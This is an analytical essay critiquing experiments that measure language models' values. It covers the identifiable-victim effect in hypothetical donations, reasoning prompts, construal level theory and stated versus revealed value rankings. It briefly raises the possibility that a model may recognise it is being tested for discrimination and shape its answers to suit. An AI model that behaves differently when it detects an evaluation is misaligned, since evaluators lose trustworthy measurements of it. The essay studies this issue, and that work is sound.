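An easier improvement is to ask for the ratings and the decisions in separate prompts. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) asked models how it would feel to win or lose sums of up to £12, and separately had them choose between a certain sum and a gamble. When models rated each sum alone, eight of the nine chat models rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Their choices largely lacked this imbalance, and their ratings did not reliably explain the choices better than the sums of money did. Small sums of money are very different from sick children, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a model's reported feelings guide its decisions.

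### From one victim to three million

In Experiment 7, the number of children facing severe hunger in Mali was 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 3,000,000. The average donation fell from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for three million, a decrease of 28%, or about 14 cents for each tenfold increase.

Part of this fall may be due to identification, since the plain version with one victim describes "A child named Amara, aged 6", while the version with ten gives no name or age. But this can't explain the whole fall. The overall average donation in Experiment 7 was $2.86, so if each number of victims had a similar number of answers, the four middle numbers averaged about $2.88. Donations therefore fell by roughly another 50 cents between those and three million victims, although none of these versions names a child.

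Raiyan expected donations to rise with the number of children, but more slowly at larger numbers. For example, a model might give $1 for 10 children, $2 for 100 and $3 for 1,000. In Experiment 7, the average donation instead fell as the number grew. A logarithmic curve fits the averages better than a straight line, explaining 6% of the variation against 2%, but this only means that donations fall faster at small numbers than at large ones.

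Both patterns appear in research on people. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026), a paper on data visualisation, reports that compassion can fade as the number of victims grows, and that people's empathy differs little between one very large number of deaths and another. It mentions one possible explanation, that people avoid feeling compassion for large groups because it would be distressing and expensive. Language models don't pay for their hypothetical donations, so if they show the same pattern, they probably learned it without having this reason for it.

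The decline gives some support to the inherited-bias view, but it varies greatly between models. The number of victims explained 33% of the variation in donations for Llama 3 70B and none for Qwen3-235B or Granite 3.3 8B. Granite gave five dollars almost every time in Experiment 1, so its donations may have had no room to vary with the number of victims. Some texts added a comparison to make the number easier to imagine, such as a crowd large enough to fill a football stadium. The comparisons raised donations at 100,000 and three million victims but didn't stop the decline.

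Raiyan argues that a rational agent should give more as the number of children rises, ideally in proportion. Proportional giving is impossible on his scale because the smallest donation above zero is $1. A model that gave $5 for three million children would have to give less than 0.0002 cents for one.

A more basic problem is that these texts vary the number of children in need, but the model always has only $5 to give. That might buy a few meals, and it would buy the same few whether the crisis had one victim or three million. A model that valued every child equally could therefore give the same amount each time, even if it cared a great deal about how many people it helped. A $5 donation therefore can't measure how much a model values helping millions of people.

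A decline is harder to defend, since the meals don't become less valuable when more children are hungry. A model's answer might reflect an assumption that governments and large charities are already responding to a famine affecting three million, while nobody else is helping Amara. It might also reflect an assumption that a large relief effort would spend more of the money on administration. Either assumption would make a decline rational, but the prompts neither confirm nor rule out either one.

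Showing one number at a time may also make models less sensitive to numbers. Marks and Vollberg described the strength of a rating as proportional to the sum of money raised to a power, ρ. Ten times the money makes a rating ten times as strong if ρ is 1, but only 1.6 times as strong if ρ is 0.2. When nine chat models rated each sum alone, ρ ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. When two of the models rated all the sums together, ρ rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. If the same holds for victims, even a model that can weigh numbers well would respond less to the number of victims in the format of Experiment 7, but this wouldn't explain why donations go down.

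A clearer test would vary how many people the money helps. The prompt could describe a programme certain to cure 10, 1,000 or 100,000 children who would otherwise die, and ask for the highest price a government should pay, with no upper limit. If a model named a lower price for 100,000 children than for 10, neither a limited budget nor doubts about whether the programme would work could justify the answer.

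## Whether the effect survives comparison and reasoning

In most of the donation experiments, a model read about one cause and named an amount to donate. Fitted utilities instead come from forced choices between two outcomes, and many current models reason before answering even when not asked to. Either difference could shrink, enlarge or reverse the preference for identified victims. Raiyan tested both, along with two other ways of changing how a model approaches the question.

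### Reading about both causes at once

People can judge cases one at a time (separate evaluation) or side by side (joint evaluation). The two can lead to opposite preferences, because a number that means little by itself is easier to judge next to another. For example, someone who reads about Rokia alongside the statistics can easily compare three million hungry children with one, a comparison the statistics alone don't provide. Raiyan reports that Kogut and Ritov found that people's preference for a single victim over a group reversed in joint evaluation.

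In Experiment 4, models read about Rokia, the statistics, or both. On average, they gave $2.94 after reading about Rokia alone, $2.78 after the statistics alone and $2.85 after both. The difference between Rokia alone and the statistics alone was d = 0.14, and between Rokia alone and both it was d = 0.07. Raiyan concludes that joint evaluation halves the effect.

The two values of d measure different things, however. When a model gives a single sum after reading both texts, the sum doesn't show which cause the model favours. Suppose a model would give $2.94 for Rokia and $2.78 for the statistics, and gives the average, $2.86, when it reads both. The gap between "Rokia" and "both" is then half the original gap, although the model's preference hasn't changed. The observed average for both texts together is within a cent of $2.86.

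The halving also disappears when the two temperatures are separated, because the donation from models that read both texts is then no longer halfway between the other two. If the three conditions had similar numbers of answers, Raiyan's averages imply that these models gave about $2.71 at temperature 0, less than for either text alone, and about $2.90 at 0.7, slightly more than the $2.88 for Rokia alone.

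### Dividing one budget

The joint condition included a second, more informative task, in which the prompt offered the model $5 to divide among Rokia, a general fund for the food crisis and itself. On average, the models gave $2.47 to Rokia and $1.28 to the fund, and kept $1.31.

| | Rokia | Statistics or general fund | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cause alone | $2.94 | $2.78 | $0.16 |
| One budget for both | $2.47 | $1.28 | $1.19 |

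By this measure, comparison made the preference about seven times as large. The three amounts add up to $5.06 instead of $5, which Raiyan attributes to rounding. But rounding three averages to the nearest cent can add less than two cents, so some replies probably didn't add up to $5. Even so, a six-cent error can't explain a difference of $1.19.

The two measures give opposite results because the causes compete only in the second. When a model reads about one cause, its donation takes nothing away from the other, so a model that approves of both can give about $3 to each. With a shared budget, every dollar for Rokia is a dollar less for the fund, and even a slight preference can determine where the money goes.

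Forced choice is closer to the shared budget, since picking one option means passing over the other. It is also stricter, because a model that always gave Rokia $3 and the fund $2 would pick Rokia twenty times out of twenty in a forced choice. Raiyan reports that most of the models gave more to Rokia than to the fund, so most would probably also favour her if they had to choose.

Identification alone may not have caused the uneven split. The text about Rokia describes how the money would help her, while the prompt doesn't explain what the general fund would pay for. The reply format also puts Rokia's donation on the first line, and Raiyan, unlike Mazeika and colleagues, doesn't mention reversing the order. A model that gives more to whoever is listed first would seem to favour her. Researchers could test for this order effect by having models divide $5 between two children with equally detailed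 descriptions and measuring how much more the first one receives.

Forced choice doesn't always compare the two descriptions of interest, either. Mazeika and colleagues compared each outcome with an average of only about 36 of the other 499. If "A person is harmed" and "Maria breaks her leg" were both in the set, the model might never be asked to choose between them. Their utilities would then depend on comparisons with unrelated outcomes, such as those involving kayaks, tax policies or new species, and might not reflect the fact that both descriptions could refer to the same accident. In this respect, a fitted utility resembles separate evaluation, even though it is based on comparisons.

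### Four instructions about reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In Experiment 6, Raiyan compared the ordinary prompt with three chain-of-thought prompts: a "standard" instruction, an instruction to think about the victims' feelings and daily suffering, and an instruction to think about lives saved per dollar and how to maximise total welfare.

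| Instruction | Named child | Statistics | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | $0.17 | 0.15 |
| Standard | $3.26 | $2.84 | $0.42 | 0.41 |
| Empathetic | $3.51 | $3.22 | $0.29 | 0.28 |
| Utilitarian | $3.15 | $3.23 | −$0.08 | −0.05 |

Standard reasoning made models give 26 cents more to the named child and only one cent more in response to the statistics. Raiyan had expected it to reduce donations to the child, as careful thought seemed to do in people. The empathetic instruction raised both amounts. The utilitarian instruction removed the preference for the child mainly by raising donations in response to the statistics by 40 cents, and it did not lower donations to the child.

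Chain-of-thought prompting usually means just telling a model to think step by step. In the standard instruction, Raiyan also tells it to consider the impact of the donation, how many people it could help and the most effective use of the money, which makes the instruction less neutral than its name suggests. The last two considerations should, if anything, favour the statistics, so the larger gap is more surprising.

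Raiyan describes the change from 0.15 to 0.41 as a near tripling. That depends on an unusually low starting point, a gap of 17 cents, whereas the ordinary condition of Experiment 2 produced a gap of 36 cents. If 36 cents is closer to the true baseline, standard reasoning added very little. The comparison within Experiment 6 is still better because those answers come from the same experiment, but results vary too much between nearly identical questions for any precise multiple to be reliable.

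The models also responded very differently. Under the standard instruction, GPT-OSS-20B favoured the statistics (d = −1.10), Granite 3.3 8B showed no preference, and Llama 3 70B Instruct had an extreme d of 6.37 because it always gave the child the full $5. The pooled d of 0.41 fits the 42-cent gap across all answers, so the 6.37 wasn't averaged into it. Llama 3 70B Instruct may still have contributed a good deal to that gap. If it answered the statistics with $3 four times out of five and $4 otherwise, its d would be about 6.4 and its own gap would be $1.80, which would account for about 11 of the 42 cents.

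### Emotion that builds on itself

Raiyan proposes that the gap is larger because a language model's reasoning can intensify its own emotion. A model writes one word at a time, and each word depends on all the words before it. If it begins its reasoning with a sympathetic sentence about Rokia, the next sentence is likely to be sympathetic too, and this buildup leads it to donate more.

If this is right, the empathetic instruction should have the largest effect, because it explicitly asks for this kind of text. But it had a smaller effect than the standard instruction, measured by either d or the gap in dollars.

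The explanation could still hold if the empathetic instruction also made models imagine the suffering behind the statistics, which would raise both donations, as happened, and narrow the gap between them. The gap may also have narrowed because models that already gave the child $5 couldn't give more. The highest average donation in the experiment went to the named child under the empathetic instruction. The results therefore fit the idea that emotional reasoning increases donations, but they don't explain why the standard instruction, which doesn't mention feelings, would produce emotion about the child and almost none about the statistics.

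A simpler explanation is that the two texts give different information. The standard instruction asks about the impact of the donation, and only the text about the child describes any impact. For a model that follows the instruction, it should therefore raise donations to the child and leave donations in response to the statistics about the same. An experimenter could test this by promising the same help in both texts. If the standard instruction then raised both donations equally, emotion would not be needed to explain the result.

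A more basic problem is that the required format puts the donation before the reasoning, as it did with the distress ratings in Experiment 8. A model that followed the format exactly would write its reasoning too late to influence the sum. Some models may have reasoned first in a separate passage. DeepSeek R1 is built to do this without an instruction, but Llama 3 70B Instruct is not. Raiyan doesn't report how often the written reasoning came first, and he accepts that someone still has to check his explanation against the models' reasoning.

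For models that stated the donation first, the instruction was only a hint about what matters. This may also explain the utilitarian result. A prompt that mentions lives saved per dollar and total welfare is close to an instruction to favor statistics over stories. A model that gives more for the statistics after reading it may be following that instruction without having changed how it weighs victims.

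Raiyan nevertheless recommends that organisations which use models to allocate resources include such an instruction. He suggests asking for the expected impact per dollar, the number of beneficiaries and the cost-effectiveness. He didn't test that exact wording, and it might introduce the opposite bias, for example if a model treated "number of beneficiaries" as a reason to favour a large programme that does little for each person over a cheap cure for one patient. Equal average donations don't show that a model avoids this bias, because nobody has established that the two texts deserve equal amounts.

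### Arithmetic or kittens

In Experiment 5, Raiyan tried to prime models with short exercises before asking about donations. One version of the prompt began with five arithmetic problems, such as finding a train's average speed. The other asked for a one-word feeling in response to each of five things, including the word "baby", a newborn kitten and a reunion with a loved one. Small and colleagues had tried similar exercises on people to test whether calculation would weaken the effect.

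Donations to the named child averaged $2.84 after the arithmetic and $3.35 after the questions about feelings (d = 0.51). The tasks made much less difference for the statistics (d = 0.09). Raiyan doesn't report those averages, but his other figures imply about $2.76 and $2.86.

| Task before the donation | Named child | Statistics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | $2.84 | about $2.76 | about $0.08 |
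| Feelings | $3.35 | about $2.86 | about $0.49 |
| None (Experiments 2, 4 and 6) | $2.94 to $3.00 | $2.63 to $2.83 | $0.16 to $0.36 |

Experiment 5 has no neutral condition, so we can't tell from it whether the arithmetic weakened the preference, the questions about feelings strengthened it, or both. The bottom row therefore comes from other experiments, which suggest that the questions about feelings had the larger effect. Compared with the ordinary conditions in those experiments, the named child received about 38 cents more after the questions about feelings and only about 13 cents less after the arithmetic. Comparisons between experiments are rough, but these give little support to the idea that doing a few sums is an effective way to reduce the preference.

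The subject of the questions may matter more than the frame of mind. Babies, kittens, home and reunions are all related to a vulnerable child and her family, so a model may continue in the same tone when it reads about Rokia. An experimenter could add a task that involves strong feelings about something unrelated, such as losing a football match, and a dull task with neither feelings nor sums, such as putting words in alphabetical order. If only the questions about babies and kittens increased donations to the child, the cause would be their subject rather than emotion in general.

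It is also unclear whether all the models did the exercises. The prompt included instructions to do them, but the required reply format had no place for answers, and Raiyan doesn't report how many models gave any.

### A lesson about the bias

Experiment 2 tested whether models correct the bias after learning about it. Half of the prompts included a short lesson about the effect, based on the one Small and colleagues gave their participants. From Raiyan's figures, the average donations work out as follows:

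| | Named child | Statistics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | about $2.98 | about $2.63 | $0.36 |
| Lesson | about $2.98 | about $2.45 | $0.54 |

The lesson had no effect on donations to the child but lowered donations for the statistics by 18 cents, so the preference for the child grew. People showed nearly the reverse pattern, giving much less to Rokia after reading the lesson and about the same in response to the statistics. Raiyan says the models' pattern closely replicates the human one, but the two results share only a drop in total giving. GPT-OSS-20B was the only model that gave the child less after the lesson without also giving less for the statistics.

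Raiyan had told the models to answer as a person would. The lesson described people as seldom moved by statistics, but didn't advise them to care more about statistics or less about individuals. A model could therefore reasonably treat the lesson as information about the person it was imitating, and lower its donation. Repeating the experiment without the instruction to imitate a person would test this explanation.

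The result may also be less reliable than it looks. In Experiment 2, the d for the preference works out at roughly 0.55 after the lesson, compared with about 0.37 without it. The first of the three texts in Experiment 3 is almost word for word the same lesson, but the d after it was 0.35. The results after two nearly identical lessons therefore differed as much as the results with and without a lesson. Raiyan reports a p-value of 0.004 for the lesson's effect on the gap, but a p-value from one experiment doesn't account for this kind of variation between experiments.

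### The summary of remedies

Raiyan's table of these results gives the effect size before and after each remedy. Only two of its five rows are like-for-like comparisons with an ordinary condition.

| Remedy | Change in d according to Raiyan | What the figures compare |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian reasoning | 0.15 to −0.05 | The same gap without and with the instruction |
| Joint evaluation | 0.14 to 0.07 | Rokia against the statistics, then Rokia against both texts together |
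| Arithmetic | 0.51 to 0.08 | Apparently the gap after the questions about feelings, then after arithmetic |
| Lesson about the bias | 0.35 to 0.19 | Apparently the gap without the lesson, then the fall in donations for the statistics |
| Empathetic reasoning | 0.15 to 0.28 | The same gap without and with the instruction |

The row about the lesson is the most misleading, because it makes the lesson appear to have nearly halved the effect when the gap grew by half. Raiyan does label the result paradoxical, and his text describes it correctly. He bases his claim of an 84% reduction on the arithmetic row, but that row starts from the condition that probably inflated the preference. The table also omits standard reasoning, which produced the largest gap in Experiment 6 and is closer to what users typically ask for than the other two instructions.

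The utilitarian instruction is therefore the only remedy that clearly reduced the effect compared with a proper baseline. Even so, it is of limited use for measuring what a model prefers, because telling the model to prefer something else changes what is being measured.

### Reasoning about lives in other countries

Reasoning seems to have had a different effect on the exchange rates between lives. In his 2025 discussion with nostalgebraist, Mazeika wrote that letting models reason brings these rates much closer to 1, so the models treat lives in different countries more equally. He said his team would soon add the results to their paper, but he gave no figures there. The unequal rates that Mazeika and colleagues highlight in the conference version come from the prompt that asks for only a letter.

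Mazeika's remark and Experiment 6 don't have to conflict. In a forced choice between ten American lives and ten Japanese lives, only nationality differs. Most people would consider nationality irrelevant to the value of a life, so reasoning can lead a model to an obvious answer. Experiment 6 presented either the child or the statistics, so the model had no second option to compare, and no obvious principle determines how much of $5 it should give. Reasoning may therefore reduce a bias when a prompt includes both options and the difference between them clearly shouldn't matter, but have little effect or even worsen the bias when the prompt includes only one.

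Time to think might also help a model recognise that it is being tested for discrimination. Answers shaped by that recognition would be hard to distinguish from a sincere judgment that the lives are equal. The same doubt applies to nostalgebraist's reworded prompt.

Mazeika compared the two sets of answers to fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking in people. He thinks models don't have a single utility function, and that the value they assign to a state of the world depends on how much computation they can use to evaluate it. This makes it harder to compare utilities from different studies. Some models can reason in a hidden passage even when the prompt asks for just "A" or "B". If such a model's utilities differ from GPT-4o's, the cause may be different values or more reasoning before the answer.

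Researchers could test whether reasoning changes the effect of abstract and concrete descriptions by having the same model make the same forced choices with and without reasoning. The instruction should say only "think step by step", with no mention of feelings or effectiveness, and the model should reason before giving its letter. The choices should also have a correct answer, which the choice between Rokia and the statistics lacks. The earlier example of the three climbers would work, because a model breaks the averaging rule if it rates every version that names the injured climber as worse than the general one. A model that broke the rule when it answered immediately but followed it after reasoning would have corrected a mistake. If it still broke the rule after reasoning, its preference for one kind of description would be much harder to dismiss as a hasty answer.

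## General values and choices in described situations

People can express a value by answering a general question, such as "Is honesty more important than privacy?", or by judging a particular case, such as that of a nurse whose patient's employer wants to know the diagnosis. Someone who ranks honesty first may still want the nurse to keep the diagnosis secret. Construal level theory, from social psychology, may explain such reversals, and several recent studies have found similar mismatches in language models. But the theory has done badly in large replications, and the studies of models were not designed to test it.

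### Near and distant events

*Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance* (Trope and Liberman, 2010), the main statement of the theory, measures distance from the self in the here and now. An event is distant if it is far off in time or space, happens to someone unlike oneself, or is unlikely. According to the theory, people think about distant events more abstractly. For example, a year before moving house they think about why they are moving, such as to have more space, while a week before they think about boxes and the price of a van.

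This may be a sensible way to plan, because the reason for an action usually changes less over time than its circumstances do. Someone planning a year ahead can rely on the reason but can only guess at the circumstances.

If abstract thinking directs attention to reasons, general values should matter more in decisions about distant events. *When values matter* (Eyal, Sagristano and colleagues, 2009) reports this effect in people. In two experiments, participants' values predicted their intentions for the distant future better than their intentions for the near future. In a third, practical considerations such as feasibility predicted intentions for the near future.

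According to the theory, distance makes people think more abstractly, and thinking abstractly leads them to give more weight to principles and goals than to means and circumstances.

### Seventy-eight laboratories

The largest test of the first part so far is *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025), which collected data from 11,775 people in 78 laboratories. Each person took part in one of four experiments and chose between a concrete and an abstract description of everyday actions. For locking a door, the options were "putting a key in the lock" (concrete) and "securing the house" (abstract). A positive d in the table means that people chose more abstract descriptions in the distant version, as the theory predicts.

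| Distance | Near version | Distant version | Original d | New d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow | Next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Space | A home near one's own city | A home near a faraway city | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Social | Done by a similar person | Done by a dissimilar person | none | −0.27 (−0.35 to −0.19) |
| Likelihood | A friend has a 95% chance of a job and will then move | The chance is 5% | none | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

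Only time had an effect in the predicted direction that was distinguishable from zero. On average, people chose 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19 for next year and 9.09 for tomorrow. The original experiment had 32 participants, but detecting an effect this small would usually take almost 5,000.

The social result was the opposite of what was expected because of the wording of the options. In a separate test, people rated the abstract descriptions as more positive than the concrete ones (d = 0.75), and participants seem to have picked flattering descriptions for people like themselves. When Calderon and colleagues controlled for this, the social effect disappeared (d = 0.006). Tests of language models need the same control, because a model that favoured pleasant wording would seem to favour abstraction.

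A published commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, attributes the failure to inattentive participants, poor translations, non-native speakers and weak or confusing descriptions of distance. Its reanalysis and new replication both found an effect of distance in time. Some of these objections fit the data poorly. About 17% of participants failed a question about the instructions, but removing them left the effect of time at 0.08, and the results didn't vary noticeably by language. The commentary is right that the checks on the distance descriptions were indirect, since participants rated a description from an experiment they hadn't taken part in. A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, suggests using such results to revise the theory instead of declaring it a success or a failure.

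Other evidence counts against the theory. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference abstract from the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, reports that 19 of 20 randomly selected studies failed to replicate with samples two and a half times as large as the originals. Calderon and colleagues also cite a reanalysis of earlier experiments that puts the effect of distance on abstraction near zero after correcting for publication bias.

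For language models, the second part of the theory, that abstract thinking gives more weight to values, matters more. An experimenter can make a model think abstractly without relying on distance, by writing the prompt in abstract terms. The multi-laboratory project didn't test this second part, which could still be true even if distance has almost no effect.

### Distance and the unidentified victim

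Distance may also affect how much people help others. Kogut, Ritov and colleagues (2018), in *How far is the suffering?*, asked 215 students at an Israeli university to help pay for a sick child's medicine. The students imagined that the child lived in their neighbourhood, their town or somewhere in their country. Some also saw the child's name and picture. Students who didn't see these offered less as the distance grew, but distance made no clear difference among those who did.

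Two other studies showed similar patterns. In one, a week after the 2016 earthquake in central Italy, people answered questions about helping either Giovanni, a young man who had lost his home, or many young people in the same situation. Those who felt far from the disaster were less willing to help the group, but no less willing to help Giovanni. Their actual distance in kilometres made no clear difference. The other study used real money and identified a sick student only by initials.

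Kogut and colleagues state that the processes they discuss fall outside construal level theory, though their results could easily be mistaken for evidence of it, especially as Liberman is a coauthor. They propose that distance weakens feelings and the sense of responsibility without changing how abstractly people think. A donor may also reasonably assume that a child somewhere in the country has more potential helpers than a child down the street. But this can't explain why distance stopped mattering once the child was identified, because a name doesn't change the number of helpers.

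The study of the sick child had only about 36 students in each of its six groups and used a one-sided test for its main prediction, which makes a positive result easier to get. The models in Raiyan's donation study showed nearly the opposite pattern. Cultural distance lowered their donations to the named child but hardly changed donations prompted by statistics.

### What the theory predicts for a model

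Construal level theory, applied to language models, predicts that a value a model endorses in general terms will influence its choices less once the prompt describes a situation, while cost, difficulty and other practical details will influence them more.

To test this, an experimenter has to change the level of abstraction but not the facts. Suppose a charity asks a model whether to tell its donors that a project has failed. Every prompt includes how much money the charity lost and how likely the donors are to leave. In some prompts, the experimenter asks the model to think about why the charity might tell them, and in others about how it would do so. The experimenter could also vary whether the decision is set tomorrow or next year. If the theory holds for models, how much importance a model gives to honesty in general should predict its advice better in the "why" and "next year" versions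 than in the "how" and "tomorrow" versions.

Even changing the date can add information, because donors may forget the project within a year, so the prompt would have to rule this out. It is also unclear what "here and now" means for a model, which has no location and may not know the date. A model could still have learned the pattern from human writing, if people write about distant events more abstractly.

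No published experiment on language models appears to vary distance or abstraction in this way while keeping the facts fixed, though a small one could be easy to miss.

The prediction makes sense only if models distinguish abstract from concrete language. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in five older, small German models. It compared the distance between pairs of nouns in each model with the nouns' difference in concreteness, as judged by 40 people. The two measures correlated modestly in four models (0.16 to 0.30) but not in GPT-2, the one most like today's chatbots in design. However, the study examined only GPT-2's initial representation of each word, before the model had processed any context.

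Newer models recognise related properties when asked. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly each noun relates to colour, touch or emotion. The best model's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.76 on average, compared with an estimated human ceiling of 0.89. But when the models listed whatever came to mind for abstract nouns, they gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and no model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37. Models can therefore report what a word relates to without using that knowledge as people do. Both studies tested single words, so they don't show whether models value abstract and concrete outcomes differently.

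### Sixteen values and three thousand dilemmas

The closest evidence comes from studies that compare a model's answers to general questions (its stated preferences) with its choices in described situations (its revealed preferences).

In an early study from 2024, Nunes and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 to complete a questionnaire about general moral values and to judge short stories in which someone does something wrong. Each model's answers were fairly consistent within each task, but its general values contradicted its judgments of the stories. Developers have replaced both models several times since, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

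Separate 2025 studies by Gu et al., Liu et al. and Chiu et al. also found a mismatch. Chiu et al. took 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity, from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. They started with 1,040 questions such as "Would you lie to save a sick child?" and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet expand each into ten detailed situations in which "you" must choose between two actions.

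*Mind the Gap*, from January 2026, uses these materials to test how much of the mismatch depends on the allowed answers. Its 24 models first chose between pairs of values, with no situation described. The stated ranking orders the values by the share of these comparisons they won. The models then faced 3,000 of the dilemmas, and each choice counted as a win for some values and a loss for others. The researchers calculated a second ranking from these results with the Elo system, which is used to rate chess players.

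They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ:

ρ = 1 − 6 × ΣD² / ( n × (n² − 1) )

Here n is the number of values (16), D is the number of places between a value's positions in the two rankings, and ΣD² is the sum of the squares of D over all the values. Identical rankings give a ρ of 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. With 16 values, a ρ of 0.7 means that a value typically moves about 3.6 places between the rankings. At 0.2, it moves about 5.8 places, which is close to the 6.5 expected by chance.

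The study ran the comparison in three ways. The last column of the table shows how closely ρ was related to a model's general capability, for the 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| General questions | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models | −0.20 (p = 0.47) |
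| "Depends" and "Equal Preference" allowed | Forced choice | Much higher | 0.58 (p = 0.02) |
| "Depends" and "Equal Preference" allowed | "Depends" and "Equal Preference" allowed | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 (p = 0.88) |

For example, Llama 3.1 405B's ρ rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when it could give a neutral answer to the general questions, although its choices in the dilemmas stayed the same. With only 16 values, ρ is imprecise for a single model, but it increased across models. Much of the apparent conflict between general values and particular choices therefore came from forcing models to answer general questions they had no firm view on.

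The correlation with capability in the second row is less certain. Pearson's r, a different measure of correlation, is 0.42 with a p-value of 0.11, so the evidence that more capable models act more in line with their stated values is weak.

### When a model may answer "it depends"

Models often gave neutral answers. On the general questions, 48.2% to 100% of answers were neutral, depending on the model. The rankings exclude these answers because "Depends" doesn't put either value first.

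The answer to "Is honesty more important than privacy?" changes with what is at stake, so "It depends" is a natural reply. But even without those details, a person using the averaging rule can weigh the possible cases and prefer one value overall.

If models answered "it depends" mainly because the question lacked detail, they should do so much less often when a dilemma supplies the details. Some models did choose readily, and Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly stuck to one of the two options. But the 8B versions of Mistral 3 gave neutral answers in nearly all the dilemmas. These models may have found the options evenly balanced, needed facts that the dilemmas didn't include, or learned in training to avoid taking sides on moral questions.

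A follow-up question could help distinguish these explanations. After a model answers "Depends", the experimenter could ask what it depends on, add that fact to the prompt and repeat the question. A model that needed the information should now choose, while one that avoids taking sides would probably say that its choice depends on something else. The same method would work for outcomes. In a choice between "A person is harmed" and "You lose $500", neutral answers should become rarer when the first option changes to "A person breaks a leg".

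Allowing neutral answers to the general questions improved the agreement, but also allowing them in the dilemmas eliminated it. This is odd, because if leaving out weak preferences makes one ranking more accurate, it should do the same for the other. *Mind the Gap* attributes the loss of agreement to having too few choices left to produce a reliable ranking. For example, if a model gave neutral answers to 95% of the dilemmas, only 150 would be left to rank 16 values.

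The researchers could check this with their existing data by drawing 150 dilemmas at random from the forced-choice results, recalculating the ranking and seeing whether ρ falls to zero. If ρ stayed near 0.7, a shortage of choices couldn't be the reason. The dilemmas in which a model still takes a side might then be unusual ones, in which some detail overrides its general values.

### Why such a gap is weak evidence about abstraction

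A dilemma contains considerations that a general question about values leaves out. In the nurse's case, the patient could lose a job, the employer has no right to the information, and the nurse can keep the secret without lying. If a model ranks honesty above privacy in general but protects the patient's privacy here, the difference seems to fit construal level theory. But the model may be responding to the added facts, and it could give them the same weight however abstractly it represented the situation.

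The choice of dilemmas can also make a model's general answers differ from its choices, even if the model is consistent. Suppose a model favours honesty over privacy in 80% of ordinary conflicts but only 30% of dangerous ones. If nine conflicts in ten are ordinary, it favours honesty in 75% of all cases, so the general answer that it usually puts honesty first is accurate. In a test made up only of dangerous conflicts, it would choose privacy 70% of the time. Chiu and colleagues designed their dilemmas to put values under stress with high stakes, so they are unlikely to be typical of the cases that a model's general answer describes.

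Rankings are also the wrong measure for testing construal level theory, which predicts that general values as a whole lose weight relative to practical circumstances. One value can fall in a ranking only if another rises, so if all 16 values lost weight equally, the ranking would stay the same or become noisier. To detect the loss, an experimenter would need dilemmas that set a value against a purely practical consideration, such as the effort of telling the truth.

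In one part of the study, each prompt gave the model its own stated ranking of values before presenting a dilemma. If general values lose influence because the details of a case distract from them, this reminder should bring the model's choices closer to its ranking. A few models did move closer, but many, including the Claude models, moved further away. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because a list of 16 values may be too long to apply. *Mind the Gap* reports that Liu and colleagues improved agreement by about 23% with a list of three values and by only about 4% with six.

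The materials that Chiu and colleagues created would allow a closer comparison. Each short question has ten detailed versions, so researchers could ask a model the short question and all ten versions and see whether its answers lean in the same direction. They would still have to remove or balance any new considerations in the detailed versions. For "Would you lie to save a sick child?", for instance, they would have to remove a version in which the lie also endangers another patient, but could keep one that only names the child and describes the hospital.

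## How the level of detail in an outcome set shapes the utility scale

Adding detail to the description of an event can change its fitted utility, even if the model values the event the same however it is described. Detail affects how consistently the model chooses and how many outcomes in the set cover the same possibility. It can also turn a small difference in utility into a large exchange rate. The calculations below on recoveries, splitting and exchange rates use invented numbers, so they show how each effect works but not how large it is in real measurements.

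### A lower utility or a less consistent choice

Suppose a language model prefers "A child recovers from an illness" to a gift of $1,000 in 75% of its answers, and prefers "Lena, aged six, recovers from measles" to the same gift in 90%. If all three outcomes have a variance of 1 in the Thurstonian model and the money has a utility of 0, the abstract recovery has a utility of 0.95 and the concrete one has a utility of 1.81. A researcher would conclude that the added details made the recovery much more valuable to the language model.

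The percentages fit another explanation equally well. Both recoveries could have a utility of 1.81, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 for the abstract one instead of 1. A wider spread would make sense because "an illness" covers everything from a cold to leukaemia. If so, the details made the model's choices more consistent without changing the average utility.

Comparisons with the same $1,000 cannot resolve this, however many the researcher runs. The researcher needs other reference outcomes, including some that the model ranks at least as high as the concrete recovery. The table assumes that each reference has a variance of 1.

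| Utility of the reference | Concrete recovery wins | Abstract recovery wins, if its utility is lower | Abstract recovery wins, if its spread is wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| 1.81 | 50% | 27% | 50% |
| 3.62 | 10% | 3% | 25% |

If the abstract recovery has a lower utility than the concrete one, the model chooses it less often against every reference. If it has a wider spread, the rate at which the model chooses it moves towards 50%, so the model chooses it less often over weak references and more often over strong ones.

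Mazeika and colleagues compare each outcome with many others, which should help in estimating the spread of its utility, but their program mostly picks pairs with similar utilities. These pairs are useful for locating a utility but reveal little about its spread. If two utilities differ by 0.2, the model should choose the outcome with the higher utility 56% of the time when both standard deviations are 1, and 53% when one of them is 2.5. Twenty answers per pair are too few to distinguish these rates.

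Their accuracy test can't detect a wrong variance either, because it checks only which outcome the utilities predict as the winner, which is always the one with the higher mean. GPT-4o's score of 92.0% is therefore evidence only about the means. The same is true of the robustness checks, which correlate the means from different versions of the question.

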